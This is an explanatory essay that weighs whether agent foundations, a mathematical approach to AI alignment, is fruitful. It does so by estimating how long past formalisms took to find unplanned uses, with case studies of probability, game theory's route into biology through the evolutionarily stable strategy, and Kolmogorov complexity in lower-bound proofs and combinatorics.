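# Time lags before formal theories prove fruitful, and how to judge agent foundations

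## The argument from missing applications and the reply that it is too early

A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions and theorems meant to make an informal idea exact. Probability theory, for example, replaces loose talk of luck with numbers between 0 and 1 and rules for combining them. Some formalisms have turned out, decades or even centuries later, to solve problems their inventors had never heard of. Many others have not, and the two kinds can look the same in their early years.

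People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans intend, disagree about the value of agent foundations. This field attempts to build a mathematical theory of idealized agents, meaning things that form beliefs and choose actions in pursuit of goals. It is about twelve years old, and few people outside it use its results. Critics suspect that the mathematics, however ingenious, does not describe anything real. Defenders answer that useful mathematics has often taken far longer than twelve years to find applications.

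### Planned and unplanned uses

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication". According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he wanted the new concept to be exact, close enough to the old one to serve the same purposes, fruitful, and, other things being equal, simple. For example, "warm" can be replaced by "warmer than", and that in turn by a temperature in degrees. A concept can be exact without being fruitful. If someone defined a person's vigour as height in centimetres multiplied by the number of letters in the surname, the definition would be exact but useless. As a criticism, "clever formalism" means mathematics that is exact but not fruitful.

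Carnap treated fruitfulness as a matter of degree. The dispute over agent foundations needs something easier to check, so here a formalism is fruitful, in a narrower sense, if it has at least one lasting unplanned use. A planned use is one that its creators built the formalism for. An unplanned use lies in a problem or field they did not have in mind, where people rely on the formalism for work they could not easily do without it.

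Dice and insurance show the difference between planned and unplanned uses. The dice story is one of seven that Peter Rowlett of the University of Birmingham collected in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (*Nature*, 2011). A French gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, had made money by betting that he could throw at least one six in four rolls of a die. He moved on to betting on at least one double six in 24 rolls of two dice, thinking his chances were the same, and lost. He asked Blaise Pascal why, Pascal wrote to Pierre de Fermat in 1654, and their letters laid the foundations of probability theory. The planned use of the theory was to settle such bets, and this one takes two short calculations. The chance of winning the old bet is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.518, and the chance of winning the new one is 1 − (35/36)²⁴, or about 0.491.

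Insurance companies, meanwhile, were limiting the number of policies they sold, because they thought each new policy increased their risk of ruin. Jakob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713, implies that selling more policies reduces this risk, because larger samples tend to match the population more closely. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year, independently of the others. A company with 100 customers expects one claim, give or take one. A company with 10,000 expects 100, give or take about ten, so its typical error is about 10% of the expected number rather than 100%. In the eighteenth century insurers began to sell as many policies as they could. Pascal and Fermat had not planned this application.

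Intentions can be hard to establish, though. Bernoulli already saw that probability applied far beyond games of chance, so insurance is a less surprising use of his book than of Pascal's letters. Alan Turing's intentions are also disputed, and his theory of computation is one of the favourite examples in the debate over agent foundations. Alex_Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, wrote in *Agent foundations* that Turing worked out the theory so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges' biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. If the commenters are right, the computer was an unplanned use of Turing's formalism rather than its original purpose.

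### What agent foundations is

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its questions concern agents in general, whatever their hardware or training method. How should an agent learn about a world that contains it, when the standard mathematical theory of learning places the learner outside? Researchers now call the study of such agents embedded agency. How should an agent evaluate an action that it will not in fact take? An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can be sure that the copy will choose as it does, yet an agent using standard causal reasoning ignores this and betrays the copy. How should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it has not had time to work out? How can it trust a successor more intelligent than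 itself, whose moves it cannot predict? The agenda also covers how to build agents that allow people to correct them and agents that learn what people value. The work was meant to help people build smarter-than-human AI that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein compared their hopes for it to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described the game as a search through a tree of possible moves and so gave later programmers the concepts they needed.

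### The argument and the reply

The case against the field can be put in two premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: People tend to find unplanned uses for a formalism that contains real insight into its subject.

Premise 2: Agent foundations has few unplanned uses.

Conclusion: Agent foundations is probably clever formalism and not insight.

William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher of science, made an early claim similar to the first premise. He held that the evidence for a hypothesis is much stronger when the hypothesis also explains cases of a different kind from those it was formed to explain. He called this consilience, a "jumping together", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* gives Newton's law of gravitation as his model case. Whewell was writing about evidence that empirical hypotheses are true. A proved theorem needs no such evidence, so an unplanned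 use of it instead supports the claim that its definitions pick out a pattern that recurs in the world. If the definitions were tailored only to their authors' own puzzle, there would be little reason for them to fit anyone else's.

People inside the field hold a version of the premise too. In *Why Agent Foundations?* John Wentworth describes the goal as finding the "True Names" of concepts such as optimization and abstraction, meaning mathematical formulations that hold up even when something is optimizing against them. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. If its designers ensure only that the signal is uncorrelated with the secret inside, a clever eavesdropper may still recover the secret from subtler statistics. If they ensure that the two share zero mutual information, a quantity from information theory, the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the signal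 alone. Wentworth adds that True Names should be easy to recognize, because they are "the things which show up all over the place". But his "acid test" is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. A formalism could pass that test before anyone outside the field had used it.

Agent foundations may also have fewer unplanned uses than most mathematics, because Soares and Fallenstein chose what they called focused problems, whose solutions would help with aligned systems in particular more than with intelligent systems in general. Such work could succeed at its purpose and still have no other applications. But they also conceded that some readers might see their work on decision theory and mathematical uncertainty as general AI theory. To the extent that it is general, a critic can reasonably look for applications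 elsewhere.

On the second premise, Nate Showell, commenting under Alex_Altair's post, wrote of a "persistent failure" to connect the field's idealized models with real systems. It is safer to say that the field has few applications than that it has none. For instance, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies how several learning agents adapt to one another, builds on reflective oracles, an idea from agent foundations. A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and it avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random. It is debatable whether the paper's subject is far enough from agent foundations to count as a different field.

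The reply has the same shape.

Premise 1: Fruitful formalisms have often gone decades without an unplanned use.

Premise 2: Agent foundations is only about twelve years old.

Conclusion: The lack of unplanned uses so far says little about whether agent foundations is fruitful.

Rowlett makes the general case for patience. Theoretical work may lead to practical applications, he writes, "but it can't be forced and it can take centuries". One of his contributors tells the story of quaternions, a system of four-part numbers that William Rowan Hamilton discovered in 1843. Lord Kelvin spent 38 years disputing their value with the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, and by 1900 most mathematicians had sided with Kelvin. An assessor at that time, with more than half a century of evidence, could reasonably have dismissed quaternions. Programmers now depend on them to rotate objects in computer games and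 robotics. Other theories found applications sooner. Game theory, for example, dates from 1944 and reached evolutionary biology in 1973.

Soares and Fallenstein did not promise that their own work would follow this path. They wrote that theory sometimes precedes application and sometimes does not, and that by starting early they risked irrelevance. Alex_Altair wrote that after a little over three years of work he did not yet have a theory that made claims strong enough to check, and that he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

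### How long is a lag?

Both sides rely on the lag of a formalism, which is the number of years from its first full statement to its first lasting unplanned use. The lag depends on which dates are chosen for those two events. For example, Rowlett places the change in insurance only in the eighteenth century, so the table uses 1750 as a round date.

| Formalism | Starting point | First unplanned use | Lag in years |
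|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Girolamo Cardano writes a book on dice, about 1550 | Insurance, about 1750 | about 200 |
| Probability | Pascal writes to Fermat, 1654 | Insurance, about 1750 | about 100 |
| Probability | Bernoulli's book appears, 1713 | Insurance, about 1750 | about 40 |
| Topology | Leonhard Euler solves the Königsberg bridge problem, 1735 | DNA, robotics and others, 1990s | about 250 |
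| Topology | Johann Benedict Listing names the field, 1847 | DNA, robotics and others, 1990s | about 150 |

The two figures for topology, the study of shape without regard to distance, differ because they start at different points in the same history. The Aperiodical's *the unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011) counts 250 years from Euler, while the article in *Nature* counts about 150 from Listing. Neither is a mistake. For probability, there is a decent case for the shortest figure, because the insurers needed the law of large numbers, which neither Cardano nor Pascal had proved. Part of the apparent wait was therefore the time mathematicians took to finish the theory.

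The end of a lag is also hard to date. In 1996 Juan Parrondo found that a gambler can alternate between two losing games and come out ahead. By 2011 researchers were investigating the effect's use in modelling viral outbreaks and reducing the risks of share-price swings. If a promising investigation counts as a use, the lag was 15 years or less, but if only a lasting use counts, the lag could not yet be measured in 2011.

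It is also unclear when to start counting for agent foundations. Counting from the 2014 agenda gives twelve years, but the agenda was mostly a list of open problems. If the count starts with a full statement of the central theory, and Alex_Altair is right that this theory does not exist yet, then the count has not begun. That helps defenders, perhaps too much, because a field that never stated its theory could never be late. It is fairer to date each finished piece separately and ask what has resulted from it.

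### "Not yet" and "never"

Statisticians call a case censored when the event of interest has not happened by the last observation. A patient who is still alive when a medical study ends is a censored case. The researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, and it would be a mistake to record a death on the last day or drop the patient from the data. A formalism with no unplanned use so far is censored in the same way, except that every patient eventually dies, while a formalism may never have an unplanned use. After twelve years without one, the first unplanned use might still come in year forty or might never come, and the record so far would look the same in either case.

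The lack of applications can still be informative, depending on how long formal theories usually take to prove fruitful. If buses normally come every three minutes, someone who has waited twelve minutes starts to think it likely that the route has been withdrawn. If they come once an hour, a twelve-minute wait means almost nothing. The critic of agent foundations is in effect assuming a short lag and the defender a long one. The usual lag has to be estimated from the histories of other formalisms.

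Those histories suffer from a selection effect, as an anonymous commenter under Alex_Altair's post argued forcefully. People retell the cases in which odd mathematics became useful and forget the rest. Rowlett's collection is openly selective, since he asked historians of mathematics specifically for stories of unplanned impact. Another commenter, aysja, accepted the point but observed that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that counting failures ignores how much the rare successes were worth.

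### What would count for each side

The critic's case would be stronger with evidence that fruitful formalisms usually show an unplanned use early, say within ten years. An impossibility result would strengthen it further, because it would show that more time would not help, but no one has produced one. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a blog post of June 2026, complains that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, yet people who give up on it do so without a principled argument that it cannot be reached.

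Defenders of agent foundations could show that the field is fruitful with a single good application. It would have to come from people working on a problem of their own, last beyond a paper or two, and fail without the formalism. A citation in an introduction would not count, and neither would success with an older theory. Cole Wyeth, also commenting under the post, reported that he had correctly predicted that language models would do reasonably well at a prediction task drawn from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. He called the connection very loose, and the theory dates from 1964, half a century before the MIRI agenda. Without an application of the field's own, defenders could point to formalisms that went a long time without applications before proving fruitful, provided the sample also included those that never did.

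Success at its planned use would vindicate agent foundations in a different way. If it helped someone align a powerful AI system, few people would care whether biologists or economists had also found a use for it.

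## Game theory in biology, 1944 to 1973

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it for economics and the other social sciences. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death, and biologists have relied on it ever since. Two eminent geneticists had earlier tried and failed to bring game theory into biology, so the case gives some idea of what has to happen before a field adopts a theory for a use its creators did not plan.

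### The theory, 1928 to 1951

The oldest part of the theory is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers games between two players in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to an opponent who notices, but one who picks heads or tails at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call such a random rule a mixed strategy. Von Neumann proved that, with mixed strategies, every finite game of this kind has a value such that one player can guarantee winning at least that much on average and the other can guarantee losing no more than that on average.

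Luce and Raiffa (1954) reported in *A Survey of the Theory of Games* that mathematicians published almost nothing more on game theory until 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had considered calling the book "Theory of Rational Behaviour". Sigmund (2005) suggests in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* that this title would have tied the theory to rationality and so made it harder to apply to creatures that do not reason.

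Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed two-person games of pure opposition and larger games in which players form coalitions and make binding agreements. A fight between two stags fits neither category, because both stags can end up injured, so their interests are not wholly opposed, and they cannot make binding agreements. John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, provided a way to analyse such games in a 27-page thesis that he submitted in May 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

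Nash offered two readings of this result. In one, rational players who know the whole game work out what to do. In the other, which he called "mass action", randomly chosen members of large populations play the game repeatedly. They need not understand it, but they learn from experience which options give higher payoffs. Nash argued that if the share of the population using each option settles down, those shares form an equilibrium. This is close to what biologists now call evolutionary game theory, with inheritance in place of learning and numbers of offspring in place of payoffs. But Nash never published the passage on mass action. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reports that it remained largely unknown for decades, and that textbook writers went on treating a mixed strategy as a player's conscious decision to choose at random.

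### Fisher and Lewontin

R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, may have been the first biologist to propose using game theory. In 1934 he had found a randomized solution to an old card game, Le Her, without knowing of von Neumann's theorem. In 1958 he suggested that the complex relations between species might be easier to understand as games of skill, but no one took up the suggestion. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes his example of a species that might be playing a mixed strategy against its predators by keeping several genetic forms.

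Richard Lewontin went further in *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961). He treated a whole population as a player against the environment, with the population's chance of surviving one more generation as the payoff. He expected natural populations to follow the maximin strategy, the one whose worst outcome is least bad. From a model of a gene with two variants, he concluded that populations would do best if each was uniform, with different variants in different populations, and that a mixture within a population would harm the species. His model was more complete than Fisher's remark but had no more influence. Biologists published very few papers on game theory in the following decade, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, and Lewontin himself lost his enthusiasm.

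Sigmund finds that both attempts lack competition within a population and payoffs that depend on how common a strategy is. Natural selection works largely through some individuals leaving more offspring than their neighbours, and a model that treats the whole population as one player cannot represent a mutant that gains at its neighbours' expense. A game against the environment also has little of the interdependence that game theory is meant to analyse, because the weather does not become harsher when more animals prepare for it.

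Fisher had used both ideas in 1930, when he explained why most species produce about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce mostly sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. This argument has the structure of a game, but Fisher did not describe it as one, and when he did write about games, he treated the species as the players.

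William Hamilton joined the two lines of thought in 1967. He studied insects whose young grow up and mate inside a host, so that brothers compete with each other for mates, and asked what proportion of sons no rival strategy could beat. Sigmund counts this as the first explicit use of game theory for competition within a species. The review *Game theory in biology* gives Hamilton less credit, because the theory of sex ratios had developed independently of game theory and he only mentioned game theory as a possible framework. He also missed the application to fighting, and in 1971 he was still explaining restraint between rivals by kinship.

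### Price's manuscript

Biologists had long wondered why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that unrestrained fighting would be bad for the species. By the late 1960s many evolutionary biologists no longer accepted this kind of argument. A male that fought without restraint would win more mates and pass on its genes even if the species suffered, so restraint had to benefit the individual.

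George Price, an American engineer with no formal training in biology, moved to London in 1967 and wrote a long manuscript, "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism", arguing that animals hold back in fights because an opponent might retaliate. *Birth of the first ESS* (2011) dates its submission to *Nature* to August 1968, while Sigmund gives 1970. The earlier date fits better with a grant application in which Price wrote that *Nature* had accepted the paper in February 1969 on condition that he shorten it. Frank quotes the application in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (1995). Price never sent a shorter version. An unrelated John Price published a similar argument in 1969, in a paper about depression. He pointed out that yielding is better when everyone else refuses to yield, and refusing is better when everyone else yields. Neither man worked out the consequences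 mathematically.

*Nature* had sent Price's manuscript to Maynard Smith to referee. In *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith recalled deciding to spend a sabbatical term in Chicago in 1970 finding out whether game theory could turn the argument into a proof. He knew that game theory existed but not what was in it. He read only about the first chapter of Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), "just to get the notation", as he said in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*. Once he had framed the problem properly, he found it "almost trivial".

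When Maynard Smith was writing up the work, he could find no published paper by Price to cite, so he tracked Price down in London and they agreed to write one together. The paper took about three years. Price wanted more mathematics, and Maynard Smith had to teach himself programming because parts of the model had no exact solution, as he explained in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*.

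### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked which behaviour, once common, would resist every rare alternative. They called it an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Let E(I, J) stand for the average payoff, in reproductive success, to an animal using strategy I against an opponent using J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

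1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent uses I, so J fails if it does worse than I against I. If the two do equally well against I, J can spread by chance until its users start meeting each other. I is then stable only if it does better against J than J does against itself.

Price and Maynard Smith tested their explanation of restraint with a simulation. The simulated animals could fight conventionally or dangerously, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning earned an animal 60 points, and a serious injury lost it 100. Hawks always fought dangerously, and Mice fled at the first dangerous move. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points and a Mouse averaged 19.5, so the population was unstable. Retaliators fought conventionally unless attacked. They averaged 29 against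 each other, while a Hawk among them averaged −18.1.

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but it narrowly fails both of their conditions for one. Mice and Retaliators never attack first, so each scores 29 against either type, and Mice could drift into a population of Retaliators. The simulation's results also depended on the risk of injury they chose. If a single dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, Hawk would become stable, because striking first would usually decide the fight.

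Maynard Smith later reduced the contest to a single move and two strategies, Hawk and Dove, and most textbooks use this simpler version. The 1973 paper had a Mouse instead of a Dove because Price, who had become intensely religious, objected to using the dove. Suppose the prize is worth 2 extra offspring and a serious injury costs 6. Two hawks fight until one is hurt, so each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, for an average of −2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, which retreats unharmed. When two doves meet, each wins half the time, for an average of 1.

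| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk's average payoff is −2p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 4p, and a dove's is 1 − p. These are equal when p is one third, where both are two thirds. If hawks make up half the population, they average 0 and doves 0.5, so hawks become rarer. If hawks make up a tenth, they average 1.6 and doves 0.9, so hawks become more common. The share of hawks therefore returns to one third whether it starts above or below that level.

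The same result holds if each animal plays hawk a third of the time. Every mutant earns two thirds against this mixed strategy, as the strategy does against itself, so the first ESS condition gives only a tie. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the mixed strategy earns (1 − 3q)²/3 more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive unless q is one third, which would make the mutant identical to the mixed strategy. Condition 2 therefore holds, and the mixed strategy is stable.

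This example also shows why it mattered that Fisher and Lewontin had chosen the wrong players. The average payoff across the whole population is 1 − 3p², which is highest when there are no hawks. But a single hawk born among doves would average 2 while the doves averaged 1, and its descendants would spread until the population's average payoff had fallen to two thirds. Anyone who asked what was best for the population would therefore have wrongly predicted a population with no hawks.

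### What filled the gap

Unfinished mathematics explains little of the delay after 1950. Maynard Smith used only a small part of game theory, and everything he needed was in print by the time Nash published *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). According to Sigmund, Maynard Smith owned Luce and Raiffa's book but did not know the large literature on Nash equilibrium, and for years he confused an ESS with a Nash equilibrium. An ESS is a Nash equilibrium with an extra stability requirement. Peter Hammerstein, a student he shared with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, eventually corrected him.

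The theory needed a small change. Social scientists had objected that real people are not as rational or well informed as game theorists assumed. Maynard Smith did not need that assumption, because he treated a strategy as something an animal inherits and a payoff as a number of offspring. Natural selection could then do what reasoning did in the original theory. He remarked that an animal could be "as thick as two planks". Nash had seen most of this in 1950. It is hard to know whether publishing the mass-action passage would have speeded things up, since biologists of the 1950s might not have read it either.

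Biology changed more. As long as biologists explained behaviour by the good of the species, they had no use for a theory of conflict between its members. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers wrote to Geoff Parker that someone ought to work out formal rules for selection acting on several interacting individuals at once. Grodwohl and Parker think that others would almost certainly have developed similar methods without Maynard Smith. If they are right, the accident of *Nature* choosing him as referee brought these methods forward by years rather than decades.

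Maynard Smith still made a large difference to how fast the idea spread. Price tended to drop projects after working on them, and few people used an equation about selection that he published in 1970 until the early 1980s. Maynard Smith kept applying game theory to new problems, refereed most of the papers and lectured so well that several mathematicians took up the subject after hearing him. By 1979 he could list eight biological problems to which people had applied it. Game theory has clearly had a lasting use in biology. Sigmund puts the number of papers on animal behaviour alone in the thousands, and *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) describes applications ranging from microbes and cancer to human societies.

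This counts as a use of game theory, though at first it owed fairly little to the mathematics of 1944. Its originator had read one chapter. Maynard Smith and Price also drew on the work on sex ratios by Hamilton and Robert MacArthur, and at first they did not know that the ESS was related to Nash equilibrium. Biologists might have invented what they needed without game theory. But the payoff table and the idea of a mixed strategy gave answers that the verbal arguments had not. Neither of the two Prices could have said that a third of the animals should be hawks. The deeper theory became useful later. Hammerstein and Selten proved that, in a standard genetic model, only a Nash equilibrium can resist every new mutation in the long run, as Selten explained at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held in 1994.

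### How long did it take?

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann proves the minimax theorem, 1928 | Maynard Smith and Price, 1973 | 45 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, 1944 | Maynard Smith and Price, 1973 | 29 |
| Nash submits his thesis, 1950 | Maynard Smith and Price, 1973 | 23 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, 1944 | Fisher's suggestion, 1958 | 14 |

The figure of 45 years is the least informative, because the minimax theorem does not cover games like Hawk-Dove, in which both sides can lose. The 1944 book is the natural starting point for game theory as a whole, but Nash's thesis is a better one for the part that biologists used. The fairest measure of how long a usable tool existed before it succeeded in biology is therefore 23 years. Counting Hamilton's paper as the first success would take six years off each of the first three figures. The 14 years to Fisher's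 suggestion measure how long it took for anyone to think of the connection. Biologists then needed another 15 years to find a version that worked.

### The view from 1954

Luce and Raiffa wrote their survey of game theory in April 1954, when the field was about as old as agent foundations is now, and they were discouraging about its planned uses. Many social scientists, who had at first expected game theory to solve innumerable problems within a few years, were now "disillusioned". An economist who treats an industry as a game has to list every option open to each firm, and future inventions may add new ones. The theory of games with more than two players, the part that mattered most to economics and sociology, had produced fewer than twenty papers in ten years. Looking back in 1994, John Harsanyi judged that two-person games of pure opposition had very few real applications outside the military,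 and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution for coalitions had even fewer. Economics was a planned use of game theory, but economists turned to Nash's side of it in earnest only in the 1970s.

Within ten years of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, mathematicians at Princeton had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, worked out how bargainers should divide a gain, and found a way to assign each member of a coalition a fair share. Several of these results repaired weaknesses in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theory, despite the two men's public criticism. *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality* (Zeckhauser, 2017) describes the field as "mostly lying fallow" until *Games and Decisions* appeared in 1957, which may be true of its applications but hardly of its mathematics.

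Luce and Raiffa defended game theory much as people now defend agent foundations, writing in 1954 that theoretical developments in physics often take decades to have an effect. They turned out to be right, but supporters of a theory with no future could have made the same argument at the time. Nothing in their survey suggested that game theory would be useful in biology, and Selten recalled that this use came as a complete surprise to most game theorists.

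A reviewer who looked beyond economics would also have found analysts working for the US armed forces using game theory to study missile defence and duels between aircraft, in which a pilot who waits gets a better shot but may be hit first. The theory had also led statisticians to reformulate much of their subject, and researchers were doing a good deal of work on its links with linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources. Military tactics are arguably close to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind, since they too involve conflicts of interest between people, but statistics is further from it. If the use in statistics counts as lasting and unplanned, the lag of game theory was under ten years, and 29 years was only the lag before its use in biology.

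## Algorithmic complexity in combinatorics, 1965 to 2009

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three people independently arrived at this definition in the 1960s while working on induction, information and randomness. Since 1979 mathematicians and computer scientists have also used it to prove theorems about other subjects, such as how long computers take to solve problems. These uses are easier to date than most, but a critic can object that the proofs never needed the theory, because one can often rewrite them as simple counting arguments.

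### Strings with no short description

A string of a million 1s has a short program, which prints "1" a million times. The number one million takes 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the program is the same for any number. A short program can also print the digits of π forever, even though they look patternless. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference to these lengths, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter put in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length for every string.

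A simple counting argument proves that some strings of every length have no shorter description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so at least one string of n bits has no shorter program that outputs it. Mathematicians call such a string incompressible. Buhrman, Jiang and colleagues show in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* that most strings are nearly incompressible. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

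No one can prove that a particular long string is incompressible. Suppose a computer searched through all the proofs that follow from some short list of axioms until it found a proof that some string has a complexity above one billion, and then printed that string. The search program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would actually be below one billion. If the axioms prove only true statements, the search therefore cannot succeed. This is Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

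### Three inventors

Ray Solomonoff had studied in Chicago under Carnap, the philosopher known for explication. He wanted a theory of induction that gave a rule for predicting how any sequence will continue. He proposed, in a 1960 technical report and then in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), that sequences produced by shorter programs should get higher prior probability. By his own account he had few rigorous results, and hardly anyone noticed the paper until Andrei Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. Agent foundations researchers later adopted Solomonoff's proposal as a model of an ideal predictor.

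Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. They specify how to calculate with probabilities but do not define what makes a particular sequence of coin tosses random. Shannon's information theory has a similar gap, because it measures the average information in messages from a source, not the information in a single one. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov filled both gaps by defining the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that produces it. *On the Logical Foundations of Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1969) proposed complexity as a new foundation for both subjects.

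Chaitin was an 18-year-old undergraduate in New York when he submitted two papers on program length in the autumn of 1965. They came out in 1966 and 1969, and the second used the idea to study random infinite sequences. *Two Decades of Applied Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1988) reports that neither Chaitin nor Kolmogorov knew of Solomonoff's work when they began.

Three people with different aims settled on the same definition, which is some evidence that it is a natural one, and this evidence was available within a decade. It is weaker evidence than an unplanned use, because all three were trying to separate pattern from chance and had the same new tool, the theory of computation. They might have agreed on a definition that helped no one else.

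### The theory in 1977

Twelve years after Kolmogorov's paper, the theory had done much of what he wanted. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who visited him in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, had found a satisfactory definition of a random infinite sequence, which Richard von Mises had begun looking for in 1919. Leonid Levin in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 independently improved the definition of complexity by requiring every program to mark its own end, which gave the theory neater laws. Chaitin also proved his incompleteness theorem.

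Unplanned uses from those years are harder to find. A generous reviewer could have counted the incompleteness theorem, because it belongs to logic, which none of the three had set out to study. But the theorem is about complexity itself and did not solve a problem that logicians already had. A better hint of later uses was Levin's work on NP-completeness, the theory of which search problems are equally hard, where he used a version of complexity with a time limit. A reviewer who missed that work could reasonably have concluded that the field was producing elegant mathematics mostly about its own definitions.

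### Lower bounds on computing time

A lower bound proof shows that no program can solve a certain problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Such proofs are difficult because they have to cover every possible program, including those no one has thought of. In 1979 Wolfgang Paul used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a lower bound for the simplest kind of Turing machine, an idealized computer with a single tape and a head that reads or writes one square at a time. He proved that the time this machine takes to recognize a word followed by the same word reversed grows at least as fast as the square of the word's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

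In outline, the proof supposes that a faster machine exists and gives it an incompressible word of n bits, followed by its reverse. When the head crosses from one square to the next, it carries only the machine's internal state, which takes a few bits to record. If the machine is fast enough, the states carried across some boundary in the middle third of the tape take fewer than n/10 bits in total to record. Suppose this boundary is left of the centre. Someone who has the list of these states can recover the part of the word to the left of the boundary by trying every possibility there and using the list in place of whatever happens on the right, because the machine will accept only the true one. The rest of the word is at most n/3 bits long and can be copied out. The whole description then takes fewer than n/2 bits, which is impossible for an incompressible word.

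Li and Vitányi call this the first lower bound obtained through Kolmogorov complexity. It was a new proof of an old theorem that textbooks already proved by counting. Li and Vitányi also name a second pioneer, Barzdin, whose 1968 paper apparently never reached the computer scientists who developed the method. Paul's paper did not circulate widely either. In 1980 he, Joel Seiferas and Janos Simon presented another paper with the stated goal of promoting the approach, and this time other researchers adopted it.

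New theorems soon followed. Computer scientists knew that a machine with one tape could simulate a machine with two in the square of the time, but not whether it could do so faster. Around 1984 Wolfgang Maass, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi independently used Kolmogorov complexity to prove that it could not. The method also settled Harrison and Ibarra's 1968 conjecture that adding a reading head to a pushdown automaton, a simple machine that uses a stack as memory, always lets it recognize more languages. Several people had tried to extend older methods to this problem but obtained only partial results.

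Kolmogorov had not planned any of this. Lower bounds concern only running time, but he pointed out in his 1965 paper that his measure ignored how difficult a program was to run, so a very simple object might take an absurdly long time to compute.

### An orderly group among 1,000 players

Li and Vitányi took the method into pure mathematics in *Kolmogorov Complexity Arguments in Combinatorics* (1994). In one of their examples, 1,000 players each play everyone else once, with no draws. A list of the results takes 499,500 bits, one for each game. A group of players is orderly if its members can be ranked so that each player beat everyone ranked lower. Some tournaments contain large orderly groups, since the best player might beat everyone, the second best might beat everyone but the best, and so on. Is there a tournament with no large orderly group?

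Suppose a tournament whose list of results is incompressible contains an orderly group of 22. A number up to 1,000 fits in 10 bits, so naming the 22 players in order of rank takes 220 bits. Their order settles all 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 games they played against each other. Replacing the 231 bits that record those games with the 220 bits of names would shorten the list by 11 bits, which is impossible. An incompressible tournament therefore has no orderly group of 22. For a group of 21, the names take 210 bits and replace 210 bits of results, so there is no contradiction.

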